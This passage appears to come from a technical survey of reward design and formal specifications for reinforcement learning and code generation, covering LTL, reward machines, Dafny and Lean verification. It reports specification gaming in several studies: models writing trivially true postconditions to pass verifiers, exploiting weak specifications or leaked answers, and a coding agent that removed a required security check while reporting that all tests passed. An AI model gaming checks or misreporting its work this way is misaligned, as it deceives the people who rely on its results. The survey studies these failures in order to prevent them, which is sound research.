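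Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking the states from good to bad. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a function that gave 0.5 points for that state.

Participants could have avoided much of this trouble by giving one point for each step without hunger. That would have been enough for any of the learning algorithms on offer, but 97% of participants added other rewards. A fixed conversion from a formula to a reward function would have prevented them from doing so. However, a yes-or-no formula suits this task badly, because the aim is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people write better rewards by giving them more structure, but they did not test this.

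Even a sound reward function may train agents well only under particular settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 functions for the same task and ranked the functions by the results. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reader therefore can't tell from a function's text how well it will train an agent. But an auditor who has the function, the environment and the discount factor can determine whether the function's best policy does the intended task.

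The failures with opposite corners suggest that people find it hard to keep several layouts in mind. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to set the weights of a reward either for several layouts at once or for one at a time. In the second case, a program combined the results. Working on one layout at a time took about half as long, and the combined reward's shortfall from the best possible result on new layouts was about 70% smaller. Some of this improvement may have come from the program that combined the rewards. Auditors might also do better if they checked an objective against one layout at a time, though this study tested only writing rewards.

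### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues took the auditor's role themselves when they reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars. Their eight checks differ in how much an auditor needs besides the text:

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | The text |
| Does it rank two trajectories as people would? | Made-up trajectories and their returns |
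| How much risk does it accept? | Made-up trajectories, their returns and an acceptable crash rate |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | Trained policies |
| Is a desired outcome missing? | The text and a list of desired outcomes |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | The text |
| Did the designers tune it to improve their agents' performance? | The history of the design |
| Does the description leave out details such as the discount factor? | The published description |

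A function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Knox and colleagues treat failure on the other four as a warning.

Reading alone showed that the functions in 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight ahead. These habits usually go with good driving but sometimes conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers more closely, and none separated such rewards from the reward for the task itself.

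The risk check solves one equation for p, the probability of a successful trip at which driving is worth the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the return of a whole trajectory. Suppose parking earns nothing, a successful trip earns 10 points and a trip that ends in a crash earns −90. Then p is 0.9, so a car that crashes on one trip in ten earns as much on average as a parked car. If the route is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To demand 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −100,000 points, though a reader might well think −90 was already strict next to 10.

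Formulas can fail the same checks. An obvious formula for the car is F destination ∧ G ¬collision, or "eventually arrive and never collide". It is false both for a car that crashes and for one that stays parked, so it ranks them equally when it should rank the parked car higher. If training maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, a parked car scores zero, and a car that arrives safely on one trip in 100 and crashes on the other 99 scores higher. Both parts of the formula are correct, so a reader who checks them one by one won't find the problem.

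### Whether trained auditors would do better

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that trained specialists with software, not members of the public, would audit robots, and that they would do much better. Some of the evidence supports this. The researchers in the LTL surveys made fewer errors than the students. In the first Lincoln Laboratory study, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, though the correlation was only 0.28. Siu and colleagues also cite older research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

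But the specialists were not reliable. The researchers in the LTL surveys got 28% of the writing questions wrong, and the specialists in the first Lincoln study were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The second Lincoln study found no significant effect of expertise, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. Each participant answered ten yes-or-no questions, so luck alone would spread the scores by about 15 points, which is the entire spread Hurley and colleagues observed. In the first study, luck accounts for only about 9 of the 20 points of spread, so those participants did differ, either in skill or in how readily they answered "valid".

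Formal methods may also be the wrong training for finding loopholes. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists mostly construct rules and get little practice looking for ways around them. Both Lincoln papers suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and auditors, might do better, but neither study tested them.

Software could have answered the Lincoln questions by searching for a losing plan, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. Designers seldom have an exact definition of what they want, so a person would still have to judge the examples the software found.

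The reply also applies to reward code. Booth's participants had relevant training and could run experiments, and about half of them still submitted a faulty function. Their 47% success rate is not comparable to the 45% in the first Lincoln study, because Booth's participants wrote rewards for a single task and the Lincoln participants judged formulas for many. The choice between reward code and formulas may also determine who can do the audit, since someone who asks a language model for a reward function is more likely to know Python than temporal logic.

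### The comparison nobody has made

There appears to be no published study in which people audit reward code and a formula for the same task. No one seems to have tested how well people read reward machine diagrams either, although *FORM* (2025) describes reward machines as interpretable. Such studies could exist outside the machine learning literature.

The closest research tests ways of explaining agents to people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a strategy game. Some saw bars for the different kinds of reward the agent expected, some saw highlights of what it was paying attention to, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. This suggests that listing the components of a reward may not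 be enough to help a reader, but the participants were not checking a written reward function for faults.

An experiment to settle this question could use a dozen small tasks like the key-and-door grid. For each task, a language model would write Python code, a temporal formula and a reward machine from the same plain description. All readers would get the same facts about the simulator, the discount factor and the labelling function, and those with a formula would also see the rule that converts it into rewards. On grids this small, a program can calculate the best policy for each objective, as Booth and colleagues did, and check whether that policy satisfies the description.

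Readers would get credit for rejecting a faulty objective only if they correctly described the behaviour that exploits it, so they could not score by rejecting it for the wrong reason. The researchers would also need to count how often readers rejected sound objectives, since an auditor who rejects everything is of little use.

The experiment would need two parts, because some faults can't occur in every form. In the first, the researchers would plant the same fault in all three versions, such as a missing rule about lava, to measure which is easiest to read. In the second, they would leave the language model's output unchanged and count the faults that remained after the audit. A form that is harder to read could still end up with fewer faults if language models make fewer mistakes in it. Both parts should include reinforcement learning engineers, formal methods specialists and professional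 auditors.

An experiment would need about 330 judgments of faulty objectives for each form to distinguish a 65% detection rate from a 75% one, or 33 people making ten judgments each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. The first Lincoln study collected 1,860 judgments, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

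## What automatic checks catch and what they miss

In the Lincoln Laboratory studies, people had to imagine plans that obeyed a formula and still lost. A computer can search for such plans systematically and run several other checks on a formula before anyone trains an agent. But it can't check whether the formula describes what the designer wants without something to compare the formula with.

### Questions that software can settle about a formula

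For LTL, a program translates the formula into an automaton and looks for a run that the automaton accepts. If there is none, nothing can satisfy the formula. Most other checks apply the same search to a combination of formulas:

| Question | How a program answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can anything satisfy φ? (satisfiability) | Search for a run that satisfies φ | Nothing satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬goal |
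| Is φ trivial? (validity) | Show that nothing satisfies ¬φ | F goal ∨ G ¬goal is true of every run, so every policy scores the same |
| Is φ at least as strong as ψ? (implication) | Show that nothing satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ | G ¬lava implies ¬lava, which covers only the first step |
| Do φ and ψ mean the same? (equivalence) | Check implication in both directions | G ¬lava and ¬F lava are equivalent |
| Can φ be true without its trigger? (vacuity) | Search for a run that satisfies φ and never contains the trigger | G(request → F deliver) is true if nobody makes a request |
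| Can any policy meet φ? (realisability) | Search a model of the environment | No policy meets F goal ∧ G ¬lava if lava surrounds the goal |

Only the last check always needs a model of the environment. The usual model is a Kripke structure, which *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes as a set of states, the permitted moves between them, and labels for the propositions that hold in each state. To confirm that a system never has a collision, a program checks that no path through the structure reaches a state labelled "collision". To determine what a policy could achieve, the program must also account for which moves the agent can choose. If outcomes are partly random, it can compute the highest probability with which any policy could satisfy the formula.

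A model makes the vacuity check more useful too, because it can show whether the robot is able to prevent requests.

The key-and-door formula without the lava condition, F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)), passes all of these checks. If an auditor tests whether it implies G ¬lava, the program will produce a run that crosses lava as a counterexample, but an auditor who thinks to test this has already found the fault. With a model of the environment, the program can instead list trajectories that satisfy the formula, shortest first, for the auditor to inspect. In the earlier example, where crossing one lava square cut the route from fifty steps to thirty, the first trajectory on the list would cross the lava.

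A program can also examine a reward machine as a graph. It can check that some path leads to the final state, that no combination of propositions triggers two transitions at once, and that the rewards around any loop add up to zero or less. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to write reward machines, requires the last of these. In one of its machines, the agent earns 0.1 points for picking up a key and loses 0.1 for dropping it. The faulty variant of the key-and-door machine, which returns to its first state when the agent drops the key, would fail this check because each trip around the loop earns a point. A standard graph algorithm can find the fault without any training.

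The test also rejects some sound machines, such as one that rewards a cart for every step its pole stays up. Passing the test also guarantees less than *ARM-FM* suggests. *ARM-FM* argues that the machine's rewards leave the best policies unchanged if no loop yields reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing, but this can fail when success is uncertain. Suppose both conditions hold, with one point for finishing and 0.1 for an optional stage. A policy that skips the stage and finishes in 90% of episodes averages 0.90 points, but a less reliable one that always completes the stage and finishes in 85% averages 0.95.

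### What can be checked in reward code

Parsing and a short trial run find syntax errors, missing variables and outputs of the wrong shape. But by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every piece of code whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, such as always returning the same number as another function. A program can always decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, though it may take a long time, because each formula can be translated into an automaton with finitely many states, whereas code can loop for ever and use unlimited memory.

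In practice, the gap is narrower. Most reward functions are a few lines of arithmetic, which an SMT solver can often analyse. Logic also loses its guarantees as it becomes more expressive. No program can decide satisfiability for every formula in first-order versions like the one in *Do It for HER*. If the environment is small enough to model completely, a program can compute the best policy for either kind of objective and check what it does. For the `near` line in the Python function, this check would show the agent waiting beside the goal when future reward is undiscounted. Logic's advantage is therefore clearest when there is no usable model.

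Without a model, a designer can test reward code on examples, as CARD does with stored successes and failures. The first key-and-door reward gives a success 11 points. If the stored failures come from agents that wandered or got stuck at the door, they earn zero points or one, so the reward ranks the success higher and passes. The pick-up loop, which earns 95 points, isn't among the stored failures until an agent finds it. After that, the test can reject any later candidate with the same fault.

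Another approach is to measure how far a reward function is from one that the designer already trusts. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first removes the effect of potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is zero if the functions differ only in shaping and scale, and one if they are exact opposites. It depends heavily on which transitions are sampled. Suppose two functions both give ten points for entering the goal square, but only one subtracts ten points for entering lava. If one sampled transition in 100 enters the goal and one in 10,000 enters lava, the distance is only about 0.05. Yet an agent trained without the penalty may run straight across lava that an agent trained with it would avoid.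 The method also requires a trusted reward function, and a designer who has one can usually train on it directly.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) replaces the trusted function with a person's judgment. Its trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Five trajectories make ten pairs, so a reward function that agrees with the person on eight of them scores 0.6. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions with and without the coefficient. Having it raised their success rate at choosing functions that trained good policies by 41%, and 82% of them preferred to have it. The study was small, but it is direct evidence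 that an automatic score can help people judge reward code. Like CARD's test, however, the score would miss an exploit that nobody has seen.

### Translating English into temporal logic

When a language model writes the formula, the automatic checks are often the only review before training. Research on translation shows how many wrong formulas pass these checks.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. The translator received each requirement with a plain-language definition of every proposition. It wrote well-formed formulas in 93.7% of cases, and 86.2% of its outputs also passed checks for satisfiability and triviality. Only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the reference formula, so by that standard about two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong.

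The researchers report that the checks caught 28.4% of the errors, but their pass rates imply about 19%, since 13.8% of outputs failed a check and 72.2% were wrong. They examined 100 of the errors the checks missed. In 41, the translator put an operator in the wrong place, for example by writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). In another 28, it mixed up similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until", which allows the second event never to happen.

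A repair program made small edits to formulas that failed a check, and 87% of them then passed. Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas matched the reference, compared with 29.1% of the formulas that needed no repair. An auditor should know which formulas were repaired, because passing the checks is weaker evidence that those formulas are correct.

Quansah and Bonnah also used the checks as a reward for training the translator. The translator could game this reward by translating every requirement as "eventually p", which would pass the checks. This doesn't seem to have happened, perhaps because the translator had already learned from correct examples. Equivalence was 27.8% with this stage of training and 18.2% without it.

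Other studies report much higher accuracy. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on 83% of its attempts. The researchers graded all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement's meaning.

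Many of the remaining errors would matter for specification gaming. One requirement allowed manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here *a* means that automatic mode is selected, *e* and *h* stand for the two conditions, and *p* means that manual override is permitted. If *e* or *h* is true, the left-hand side is false, so the whole implication is true. The formula therefore allows override in exactly the situations where the requirement forbids it, even though it looks plausible. Only 17% of attempts at this requirement were right, and several models made the same kind of mistake, so generating more formulas and choosing the most common one might not have helped. Of roughly 115 wrong formulas in the study, the researchers noted 23 that could be true when the requirement was violated and 32 that left out part of the requirement.

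Formulas can also be too strict. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a spacecraft's navigation system must eventually select one of four computations after entering a certain mode. GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required the selection immediately. An agent trained on such a formula would lose reward for an acceptable delay, which is a fault but not a loophole. An implication check against the intended formula can distinguish an overly strict formula from one with a loophole, because the strict formula implies the intended one.

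Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 112 aerospace requirements. When it wrote formulas directly, it identified 98.5% of the propositions but got only 43.8% of the formulas right, mainly because it had trouble combining the propositions. The researchers then had it break each requirement into a tree of conditions and time operators, which a fixed program converted into a formula, and accuracy rose to 88.4%. Removing the tree lowered accuracy to 65.2%, while removing the automatic review of the tree's structure lowered it only to 84.8%. Making the task easier for the model therefore helped much more than checking its output.

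*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on three sets of instructions, most of them for robots. A typical instruction is "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2". Claude Opus 5.5 matched the reference formula in 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of cases on the three sets, and GPT-6 Astra did about as well. Accuracy was lowest on sentences with deeply nested conditions.

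The researchers also built a small translator that can't write an ill-formed formula. For two of the sets, it answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For the nested sentences, it chooses one symbol at a time from a permitted list. Even so, between 5% and 34% of its formulas were wrong, depending on the set.

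| Study | Task | Translator | Well formed | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Technical requirements from 13 fields | Specially trained model with 3 billion parameters | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o, directly | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | GPT-4o with an intermediate tree | 100% | 88.4% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements | GPT 5.2 | Not reported separately | 83% |
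| Schön and colleagues | Three sets of instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported separately | 74–97% |
| Schön and colleagues | The same | Small specialised translator | 100% | 66–95% |

The translators can't be ranked from the table because the studies differ too much. Quansah and Bonnah used a small model and counted only exact equivalence to one reference formula. The general-purpose models they tested for comparison, the best of which scored 15.4%, date from 2024, so their benchmark doesn't show how well current models would do. Their requirements also cover many fields and contain formulas nested up to 22 levels deep, while many of the robot instructions follow a few familiar patterns.

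Another difference is how much help the translator gets with propositions. When English and colleagues replaced each proposition with a placeholder, a trained translator got every formula right on their three datasets, but the best combination of systems was right in 46% to 60% of cases when it also had to match the words to conditions in a specific simulated world. For example, a warehouse robot told to "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" needs the proposition deliver(bench, loading_dock). A formula with the right operators but the wrong proposition passes every check of its logic. The language models in this test were older and fairly small, so newer ones would probably do better.

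English and colleagues suggest testing each formula on two example runs, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. The share of formulas that classified both runs correctly was almost the same as the share they report as accurate. The two figures are identical for two of the three systems, which suggests that the researchers may have computed both in the same way, so the match may exaggerate how well the method works. A single violating run also tests only the rule it breaks. For example, a run in which the agent opens the door without the key won't show that the formula omits the rule about lava.

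### Reward machines written by language models

A language model can write the reward machine directly. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) gave Gemma-4-31B descriptions of 12 tasks, such as visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The model chose the propositions, then wrote a machine for each task, and did this ten times. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to expert-written ones and six were malformed. When the model was given the propositions, all 120 were correct.

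A syntax check would reject every wrong machine in this test. This is much more encouraging than the translation results, though the tasks were simple and their descriptions nearly spelled out the stages. The agents' success rates don't add to this evidence, because Parac and Ardon trained the agents on the expert-written machines.

However, they used a vision-language model as the labelling function, which received only images. On one task, a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. With perfect labels, 97% of attempts succeeded. With the model's labels, success fell to 16% if the program treated every label as correct, and to 53% if it kept a probability for each machine state. The model had trouble recognising a closed drawer or window. The machine was the same in all three cases, so no check of the machine could have predicted the difference. The researchers had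 to compare the model's answers with correct labels on a set of recorded trajectories to estimate how often it mislabelled each proposition.

In *ARM-FM*, language models also wrote the labelling functions, as Python code. Creus Castanver and colleagues had models of different sizes write machines and labelling code for 1,000 small grid tasks, and another language model judged whether the results were correct. Larger models did better. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. These judgements are weaker evidence than Parac and Ardon's comparison because they didn't come from an equivalence checker or a trained agent.

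The same researchers also report where people had to intervene. For one task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key, and a person asked the model to add one. For another, the machine gave too little reward for intermediate steps. On robot-arm tasks, the agents grasped an object but didn't move it to its destination, so a person changed the size of the rewards and left the events as they were. The original version would have passed a check of the machine's logic because its stages were correct.

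### A reward template checked by a solver

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) combines generated code with formal checks. A behaviour tree organises a task into branches. At each step a signal passes through the tree, and each part returns success, failure or "still running". In the paper's template, every subtask has one condition for being complete and another for being near the relevant object. The agent receives a reward when a condition becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. The tree also restricts the agent's actions, for example by allowing only movement until the agent is near the door.

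GPT-5 fills in the subtasks, the conditions and the permitted actions. It writes each condition as a Python function that returns an expression for the SMT solver Z3. The language model is therefore still writing code, but only code that the solver can analyse. Z3 then checks the conditions on all the trajectories of 25 steps that a model of the environment allows:

| Check | What Z3 has to establish |
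|---|---|
| Completion | Every trajectory that ends with the task complete also completes the subtask at some point |
| Proximity | The agent is always near the object on the step before it completes the subtask |
| Non-triviality | There are several trajectories on which the completion condition is never true, and several on which the proximity condition is never true |
| Persistence | There are several trajectories that complete the task without undoing any subtask |

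In symbols, the first check is

g₂₄ → (ψ₀ ∨ ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψ₂₄)

where g₂₄ means that the task is complete at the last step, and ψₜ that the subtask is complete at step *t*. The non-triviality check is needed because a condition that is always true would pass the first one.

Z3 found a fault in a condition for opening a door. GPT-5 had written that the door's state must be "open", but the agent hides the door when it stands in the doorway, and the simulator then reports the state as −1. The condition therefore became false as the agent walked through, so no trajectory could pass the persistence check. GPT-5 changed the condition to also accept −1. This works in the grid, where the agent hides the door only by standing in the doorway. On a robot with a camera, a condition like this could reward the robot for losing sight of the door.

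In a task with a robot gripper, the Z3 solver found a trajectory on which the block reached its target before the gripper counted as near. GPT-5 fixed this by increasing the distance that counts as near. The new condition passed, but the solver could not check whether the designer wanted a looser threshold.

These checks prove properties of an assumed model. For the grid tasks, Potteiger and colleagues wrote the model to match the simulator's rules and conclude that the verified properties hold during training for trajectories of 25 steps, but episodes in those tasks can last 190 or 500 steps. For the gripper, the model simplifies the physics, so a proof about the model may not hold in the simulator. The persistence check also assumes there are no random events, but half of the training experiments included them, such as the agent dropping the key.

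The system also assumes that a condition is correct if Z3 runs for 15 minutes without finding a counterexample. This never happened in the experiments, where each check took less than ten minutes, but it could on larger tasks. Without a model, the designer can test the conditions on recorded demonstrations, but this covers only the strategies in the recordings. For example, if the expert always drops the key after opening the door, no demonstration will pass the persistence check, even though the conditions are sound.

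On the hardest grid task, agents trained with the full method succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on average, compared with at most 70% when the tree didn't restrict their actions. On one gripper task, agents rewarded only once for each subtask almost never succeeded, while those trained with versions that also penalised undoing a subtask succeeded in more than 60% of attempts. Under the one-time reward, an agent that drops the block gets nothing for picking it up again. The researchers did not train agents on the conditions from before Z3's corrections, so the results don't show how much the verification contributed.

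None of the checks covers the policy that maximises the reward. They compare each condition with a human-supplied formula for completing the task. In the grid tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, that formula requires only that the agent be on the goal square. If the board also contained lava, a tree that let the agent cross the lava could pass every check.

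## Language models trained to satisfy formal program specifications

Researchers also use formal specifications to train language models to write software. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the model's code meets its specification. In the simplest setup, the model receives one point if the proof succeeds and nothing otherwise. This is a useful test of how far exact semantics prevent gaming because it avoids many of the problems that arise in control tasks. The verifier analyzes the program itself instead of sensor readings, and the reward is calculated without weights, discounting or smoothing. The model is also far more capable than the small networks used in most control experiments. If it still games its reward, the most likely cause is that the specification's requirements are wrong or incomplete.

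### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its specifications consist mainly of preconditions (`requires`), which limit the inputs a method has to handle, and postconditions (`ensures`), which state what must be true of its output. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use an example much like this one:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
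  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The method takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns a number at least as large as every number in it. The verifier turns the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to the solver Z3. If Z3 proves them, the code meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs someone chose. The verifier sometimes rejects correct code because it can't find a proof. Programmers can help it by adding loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.

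The specification resembles a definition of the maximum but omits the postcondition that the output must be one of the numbers in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it therefore permits 100 as well as 5. A method that added up the absolute values of all the numbers would also satisfy it. The verifier can't detect the omission because it compares the code only with the specification as written.

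Current models are very good at satisfying formal specifications. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write code and proofs. On held-out tasks, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on a benchmark of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on a benchmark drawn from real Python projects.

### Specifications that are true of any program

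In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave language models finished Dafny code and trained them to write its specification. A model earned reward if its output compiled and if the verifier accepted it. The models learned to omit clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that are true of any program. In one case, the postconditions included the statements that 500 is at most 5,000 and that the text "abc" equals itself.

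The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let P and Q be the preconditions and postconditions. The verifier has to prove two implications:

P_ref → P_new

P_ref → (Q_new → Q_ref)

The first test requires the new specification to cover every input the reference covers, and the second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the output on those inputs. If the reference defines the maximum fully, the `Max` specification above fails the second test, because it allows a number that is larger than everything in the list but not in it.

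The table gives results on 512 held-out programs for the smallest and largest models:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters: verified | As strong as reference | 14 billion parameters: verified | As strong as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| The same, plus reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

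The verification reward alone raised the larger model's verified share by 30 percentage points, but raised the share as strong as the reference by only three. The reward for strength improved quality much more, but reduced verification somewhat. Nearly half of the larger model's specifications were still not as strong as the reference.

Under the verification reward, about 78% of the smaller model's verified specifications fell short of the reference, compared with 60% for the larger model, assuming that every specification that matched the reference also verified. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in control tasks, where larger networks gamed their rewards more. The larger language model probably did better because it could more often write a strong specification that also passed, so it had less to gain from a trivial one.

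The comparison with the reference may also overrate the generated specifications. In one example, a method reports the row and column of a marked square. The generated specification requires that if both numbers are −1, there is no marked square, and if neither is −1, they give its position. Yan and colleagues describe this as strictly stronger than the reference, but it permits the output (−1, 0) for any grid, and the reference forbids that output. The specification may have passed because the verifier made the comparison inside the original program, which presumably never returns such an output.

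If a reference specification is weak, a reward based on it also stops being useful once the model writes a stronger one. Huang and colleagues show this with a method that searches a list for a name. The reference required only that a reported match exist, so a method that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. A model trained in the style of *Re:Form* added the requirement that a match in the first position be reported. Its specification was then stronger than the reference and earned full reward, so the reward gave no incentive to cover the other positions.

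Their alternative scores a specification without a reference specification. They run the program, change its output to a wrong one, and reward the specification for ruling out the wrong output. For the search method, the reference ruled out two of eight wrong outputs, the *Re:Form*-style specification five, and the specification from their own method all eight. On a harder benchmark, specifications from their 7-billion-parameter model ruled out an average of 24.3% of wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% for the *Re:Form*-style model.

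The verifier is still necessary, because a specification that no output can satisfy rules out every wrong output. When the researchers removed the reward for verification, a smaller model's specifications ruled out more wrong outputs, but they passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. The method also treats the program's own output as correct, so it can't reveal a bug in the program.

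The automatic checks that Quansah and Bonnah used as a reward have the same limit. A triviality check would catch "abc equals abc" but not the one-sided rule about matches.

### Programs that satisfy a weak specification

In control, an agent searches for behaviour that satisfies a fixed specification. Tan (2026) studied the equivalent for programs in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. A 7-billion-parameter language model received a plain description of a programming task and a fixed Dafny specification, and had to write the code. A filter rejected answers that changed the specification or told the verifier to skip the proof. Code earned 1 point if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled.

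On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because of the partial credit, the share of verified programs at that peak could have been anywhere between 53% and 58%. Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks for which the system had kept a record, and found three patterns:

| Pattern | What the model did | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial postcondition | The specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned zero | Content |
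| Leaked answer | The specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it | None for the program's user, but the model learned little |
| Credit for compiling | The model settled on templates that compiled but did not verify | Conversion |

On Tan's reading, the verifier was right and the specification was too weak. The reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given".

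That explanation fits the trivial postcondition best. A program that calls the leaked function gives the right answer on every input, which is enough for a user who only wanted the answer. But it defeats Tan's purpose of teaching the model to devise algorithms. *CLEVER* tries to prevent such leaks by using specifications that a computer can't run as code. According to *WybeCoder* (2026), this doesn't always work, because a model can easily turn a non-executable definition of the Fibonacci numbers back into a program.

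The credit for compiling is a shaping reward. It reintroduced a kind of error that the verifier's verdict alone had excluded, because training can favour programs that fail verification. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and if none of them verifies, the ones that compile still score higher than the rest.

Partial credit can be designed so that adding trivial facts earns nothing. Ma and colleagues fix the list of facts to be proved before the model starts and reward it for the weighted share it proves. A complete proof scores at least 2 points and an honest partial proof at most 1. An answer that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores below zero. On the Dafny benchmark, the success rate was 93.5% with this reward and 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward. These safeguards protect the specification from tampering but don't fix a specification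 that was weak from the start.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how often Tan's model exploited a weak specification. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks from a wider collection for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and kept 1,149. These included 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first experiment. Some tasks were removed just for being too easy, so these figures don't measure the share with faulty specifications. On the filtered tasks, average reward peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. Training that gave the model up to four attempts, and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure, raised the verified share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

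### Errors in carefully written specifications

Language models translated many of these specifications, but people wrote the 161 specifications in *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They spent about 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems write their own specifications from the same descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the human-written ones. When a proof failed, the system had to explain why. This process found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 more cases, the description had more than one reasonable reading. An earlier study that used automatically generated tests had flagged only 18 specifications.

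These errors limit any remedy that relies on a reference, since a model rewarded for matching a faulty reference will learn its faults. Equivalence can also be trivial, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent.

The same study suggests a promising way to audit formulas. A designer could have several language models formalise a description independently, then use software to find a case where the formulas give different results. However, this method misses mistakes that all the models share, and several models made the same mistake about manual override in Newcomb and Ochoa's study.

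### Conflicts found before an agent starts

Contradictions between a task's description and its tests can also lead a model to game the task. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a coding agent that, given such a task, removed a security protection the description required it to preserve and reported that all the tests passed.

Their system looks for these conflicts before a coding agent starts work. One language model turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalises the tests separately. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks a proof of

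¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

The proof shows that no program *f* can satisfy both the specification and the tests. Anyone can recheck it without trusting the models. But it applies only to the formal versions of the specification and tests, which may not match the originals. The researchers inspected 60 of these proofs by hand and judged the formalisation faithful in 52.

They evaluated the system on 349 real software tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. The best model for detection found 72.8% of the conflicts, and the best for proof certified 51.1%. The comparison with an ordinary AI judge, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both, is less one-sided than the headline figures suggest:

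| Result | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Wrongly cleared the task | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantages are that it can prove a conflict exists and can return an inconclusive result instead of wrongly reporting that there is none. If only one task in 20 contained a conflict, about two-thirds of SpecGuard's alarms would be false. SpecGuard flagged nine of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public software projects, eight of them with a proof.

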